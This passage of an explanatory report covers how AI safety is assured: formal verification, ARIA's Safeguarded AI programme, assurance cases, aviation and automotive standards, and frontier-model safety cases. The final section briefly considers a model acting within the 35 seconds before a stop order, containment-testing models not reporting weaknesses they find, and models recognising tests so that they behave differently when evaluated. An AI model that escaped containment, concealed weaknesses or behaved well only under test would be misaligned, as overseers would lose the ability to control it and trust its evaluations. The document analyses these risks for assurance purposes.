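Suppose, for contradiction, that the system could prove such a statement for some very large n. A short program could go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print its x. The program needs to contain only the system's rules and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But it prints x, so the complexity of x is less than n, which contradicts what the system proved.

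This argument would work just as well with "2 + 2 = 4" in place of P(x), because the part that the system cannot prove is K(x) > n, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. It therefore does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. Suppose the policy is that a car's speed must not exceed 100 km/h, and x consists of a million random bits of sensor data and the output "60". Then x is very complex, but the proof of compliance is one line, since 60 is less than 100. More generally, if a program that always finishes can check a policy, an ordinary formal system can prove compliance in every compliant case, however complex the data. Turing's and Rice's work had already shown that some policies have no such program.

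The theorem excludes a certificate that an AI's input and output are very complex, but a safety guarantee does not need one. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which is sensible and consistent with the theorem. If the broader conclusion were true, this remedy would fail too, because a fixed program has to check those proofs.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author. The original plan was to build "gatekeepers" that check an AI's proposals against a world model and a specification, and to show that they work in business. Ammann writes that this was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through such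 gatekeepers.

The programme had three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025 and moved its £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon produce most of the abilities the strand was meant to create.

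ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, but let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This is a problem for the original plan because a gatekeeper protects the public only if people cannot easily use an equally powerful AI without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

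The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, from systems for containing AI agents to code on Android devices. Proving security requires a model of the hardware and of what an attacker can do, but not a model of society or a definition of harm. This approach has worked before. Between 2012 and 2017, a project run by the US agency DARPA built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. AI has since made this kind of proof much cheaper, as Anthropic showed with its 123 libraries.

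The physical side of the programme has produced less so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with companies on possible uses. Theorists are still developing a common language for models that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. The programme ends in late 2027.

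In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann concedes that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system is still hard. The security teams therefore work in eight-week cycles, and in each cycle an independent group attacks what they have built. The attackers can look for weaknesses that the specification or hardware model omits.

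## How is the evidence judged before an AI component is used?

Before a learned component goes into service, someone has to decide whether the evidence about it is good enough. The evidence usually comes in pieces, such as a proof about one kind of decision, tests on last year's data and a guard against one hazard. An assurance case is a structured argument that joins these pieces. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy in which evidence supports the lowest claims and each step combines several smaller claims to establish a larger one, up to a top claim such as "safe enough to use".

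### A case for a congestion controller

Suppose a company wants to use a learned congestion controller, similar to C3, for file transfers between its offices. A neural network adjusts the window Cubic calculates several times a second. A guard switches the neural network off if it keeps the window below half of Cubic's value for five seconds while queues are short. The top claim is that the controller is good enough to replace Cubic for these transfers. In the table, a "serious slowdown" means a transfer runs at less than half the speed it would reach with Cubic.

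| Subclaim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The window never falls below a quarter of Cubic's | A proof about the ordinary code that limits the network's output | Several reductions in a row may multiply |
| At most one transfer in 1,000 suffers a serious slowdown | None in 3,000 transfers on randomly chosen recordings of the company's links | The tests had only one learned sender at a time |
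| A serious slowdown ends within about five seconds | A proof about the guard's switching code, and tests with a deliberately broken network | The guard uses the same delay measurements as the network |

In each row, the subclaim can be false even if the evidence is sound. The proof in the first row covers only one decision. If Cubic continues from the window the network has just set, four successive cuts, each to a quarter of the current window, leave 1/256 of the original. The guard could fail for the same reason. A network that cut the window by 40% each time would never go below half of Cubic's latest value, but after five cuts only 8% of the original window would remain. The engineers could fix both problems by making the code store the window from before the first cut.

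The tests in the second row used recordings, which do not react to the sender. Once every office has the controller, each copy will respond to queues that the others create. The 3,000 good transfers by a single sender are no evidence of how the copies will behave together, so the engineers need tests with many learned senders on one link.

In the third row, a faulty clock could make delays look long. The network would then shrink the window, and the guard would accept this as a proper response to congestion. A guard that occasionally switched briefly to Cubic and compared the speeds would not depend on the clock.

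Small doubts about subclaims add up, just as the failure rates of combined contracts do. If the company is 95% confident in each of three subclaims, it can be sure only of being at least 85% confident that all three are true. With twenty such subclaims, that guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

### Confirmation bias and defeaters

Many assurance cases lack anything like the table's last column. The people who write them usually want approval for a system they have already built, and people who want to reach a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson of MIT made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

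The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case left 40% of the hazards open, and the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

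Bloomfield and Rushby respond with a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, which requires the people writing an assurance case to search for defeaters. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not follow, such as the three objections in the table. For each defeater, they must refute it with evidence, change the system, or record it as a remaining doubt and argue that the risk is tolerable. Refuted defeaters stay in the case so that a reviewer can see what they considered. The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn.

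The authors must also justify why the subclaims are enough. In the congestion example they are not, because the controller can set the window to four times Cubic's value, so it could crowd out everyone else's video calls while all three subclaims remained true. The company needs a fourth subclaim about other traffic.

Assurance 2.0 also changes how people weigh evidence. Good evidence is much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the company wants to know whether serious slowdowns affect 1 transfer in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. A run of 3,000 transfers without a serious slowdown has a 97% chance of occurring at the lower rate and a 5% chance at the higher rate, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. For a run of 100, the chances are 99.9% and 90%, so it barely distinguishes the two rates, although a biased author could report both runs as "no failures".

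The search for defeaters works only if the people doing it want to find some. A team can formally meet the requirement by listing only objections that it already knows how to answer. For AI components, some defeaters have no good answer. For example, any perception network may miss a kind of pedestrian that nobody tested, and more tests can make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

### Why aviation's software rules fit badly

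The main guidance for airliner software, DO-178C, sorts software by what a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Developers write requirements, refine them until a programmer can work from them, and record which requirement each piece of code serves, which is called traceability. They then derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercise.

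Suppose a warning should sound when an aircraft's wheels are up and it is below 500 feet. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and one test that sets off the warning might be enough. At level B, the decision must also come out both true and false, which takes two tests. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three: wheels up below 500 feet, wheels down below 500 feet, and wheels up above 500 feet. If some code never runs in tests based on the requirements, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

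A neural network can pass the coverage check without providing any evidence of how it behaves. Most of its computation is matrix multiplication, which takes only a few lines of code. One test runs all of these lines, and would still do so if someone replaced every weight with a random number.

In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed measuring how many of a neural network's units a set of tests activates, instead of how many lines of code the tests run. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that tests designed to activate more units found fewer faults, so this measure is a poor substitute for counting lines.

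Traceability fails for a related reason. The code that multiplies the matrices traces to a clear requirement, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights. DO-178C requires developers to check that each value in a data table is correct, but nobody can say what the correct value would be for one weight among a million. Terrier (2023) argues in *No Trust without regulation!* that engineers can justify any value in a conventional program by the requirement that produced it. He thinks this is generally impossible even for a network's hyper-parameters, which are settings such as the number of layers, because records are missing and the task isn't precisely stated.

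A more flexible US proposal, the Overarching Properties, leaves the difficulty in place. It replaces many detailed requirements with three general ones, but one of them is still that anything not derived from a requirement must be harmless. This condition might cover an unused library function in conventional software, but it covers all of the weights in a neural network.

### The replacements

The new rules and standards for learned components are at different stages.

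| | Status in late 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| General AI rules from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator | Proposed, not adopted | Advanced automation |
| ARP6983/ED-324, an aviation engineering standard | Draft | Reinforcement learning, learning during use, software above level C |
| ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles | Published in December 2024 | No level of automation |

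In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information that has no link to a decision.
- Level 1 helps people to understand a situation or decide.
- Level 2 decides or acts itself, under human oversight.
- Level 3 acts with little or no human intervention at the time.

EASA's first proposal, from November 2025, covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone website, says the first proposal excludes systems that could fail catastrophically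 and systems that keep learning in use. In June 2026 EASA extended its draft guidance, which is separate from the rules, to Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

These levels measure how much the AI does by itself, not how much harm it could do. A Level 1 system that gives bad advice in the last seconds before landing may be more dangerous than a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin temperature. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

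Developers will have to show how they selected and labelled their data, and whether the data represent the conditions of use. They also need evidence that the component performs well enough throughout its operational design domain, and a plan for noticing if it gets worse in service. EASA's guidance calls for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that statistical tests alone cannot satisfy this requirement.

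EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each, as *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains. If a component has five inputs and engineers divide each into ten ranges, there are 100,000 boxes, and a simulator can test them all. With twenty inputs there are 10<sup>20</sup> boxes, so the engineers need a way to ignore most of them. For a camera, they would have to use conditions such as light, rain and distance instead of pixels, and could still leave out an important one.

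EASA treats AI tools that help engineers differently from AI components. If something independent fully verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. An AI that writes proofs for a trusted checker could qualify for this exemption, although people would still have to judge the specification.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is preparing the more detailed ARP6983/ED-324. The draft treats a model and the software that prepares its data as one unit, and how strict the process must be depends on the effect of a failure. The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation that gave June 2026 as the publication date. The standard was still a draft in October, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), and EUROCAE's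 *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 for publication.

The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and do not change after training. The congestion controller would not qualify, even for an unimportant data link on an aircraft, because it learned from rewards (reinforcement learning). The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later edition.

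Under the level C limit, a failure could injure people or overload the crew, but should not cause a crash. Regulators usually want at most one such failure per 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about four months on 100 test rigs. For catastrophic failures, it would take 10,000 times as long. The first edition's limit is therefore near the point where testing can no longer provide most of the evidence, although the committee's stated reason for the limit is caution about a new technology.

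The presentation also describes a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". "Correct" must mean something weaker here than it does for seL4, because the presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles, apart from mopeds. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data from collection onwards, test it, monitor it in use and present the results as an assurance argument. The specification does not set a single acceptable failure rate, so each manufacturer has to justify its own. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), one architect of driver assistance systems gave the target as 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour, which is far lower than a test programme can demonstrate.

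### What regulators have approved

Regulators have approved at least one aircraft system that contains neural networks. In December 2025, Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, announced special conditions for AI on aircraft and its approval of a runway warning system made by Embraer. The system warns pilots if the aircraft may not be able to stop before the end of the runway. Its neural networks are small and have "frozen" weights. ANAC puts the system at Level 1 because it gives warnings and cannot operate the controls.

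EASA approved Embraer's runway warning system for the E-Jet E2 family in July 2026, after its approval in Brazil, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026). The article mentions algorithms but not neural networks, so the link to ANAC's announcement is likely but not certain. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had expected EASA to approve AI first for this kind of warning, then for systems that detect other aircraft.

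Runway warnings are a sensible place to start. The system uses a few numbers with clear meanings, including speed, weight, flap position, braking ability and the state of the runway. Engineers can calculate the stopping distance from physics and use that as a specification to check the network's answer against. If the network misses a danger, the pilots are about as safe as they would have been without it, unless they have come to rely on the warning.

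Cameras are harder because they have no such specification. Daedalean, a Zurich company, uses cameras and machine learning to detect other aircraft and guide landings. It trains its model on one set of data, verifies it on another and then locks the model. In August 2025, its chief executive hoped to have the first certificate by the end of the year (Scerri, 2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*).

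Approval works differently for cars. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and driverless taxis carried passengers years before ISO/PAS 8800 was published. Private firms offer certificates based on such specifications, but a certificate for a company's development process does not show that a particular network recognises pedestrians.

### Safety cases for frontier models

US law does not require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a language model, so developers judge much of the evidence themselves. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases for its most capable models. The company requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public.

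The stages matter because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The top claim also has to change from one stage to the next. In research, it might be that the model cannot act outside the training system. For use by staff, it might be that the model will not misuse the company's code and passwords. For release, it might be that strangers cannot use the model to cause serious harm.

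OpenAI has some evidence for a claim of the first kind. Its frontier training has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A reviewer looking for defeaters would ask what a model could do in 35 seconds, and how long it would take someone to notice a problem and give the order. They would also ask whether the models testing the containment might all miss the same weaknesses, or fail to report those they find.

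Claims about how a model will behave are harder to support, because models can recognise tests. If a model would behave well in a test regardless of how it would behave in use, a good test result is not evidence of its behaviour in use under the Assurance 2.0 standard.

Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to want a favourable result, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given some of them access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

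OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares its METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access is similar, but these assessors have only the powers the companies agreed to, whereas bank examiners have legal authority. The agreed scope can also leave out the part of the company with the worst problem. If an assessor's strongest objection depends on a confidential detail, the public may see only that a passage is missing.
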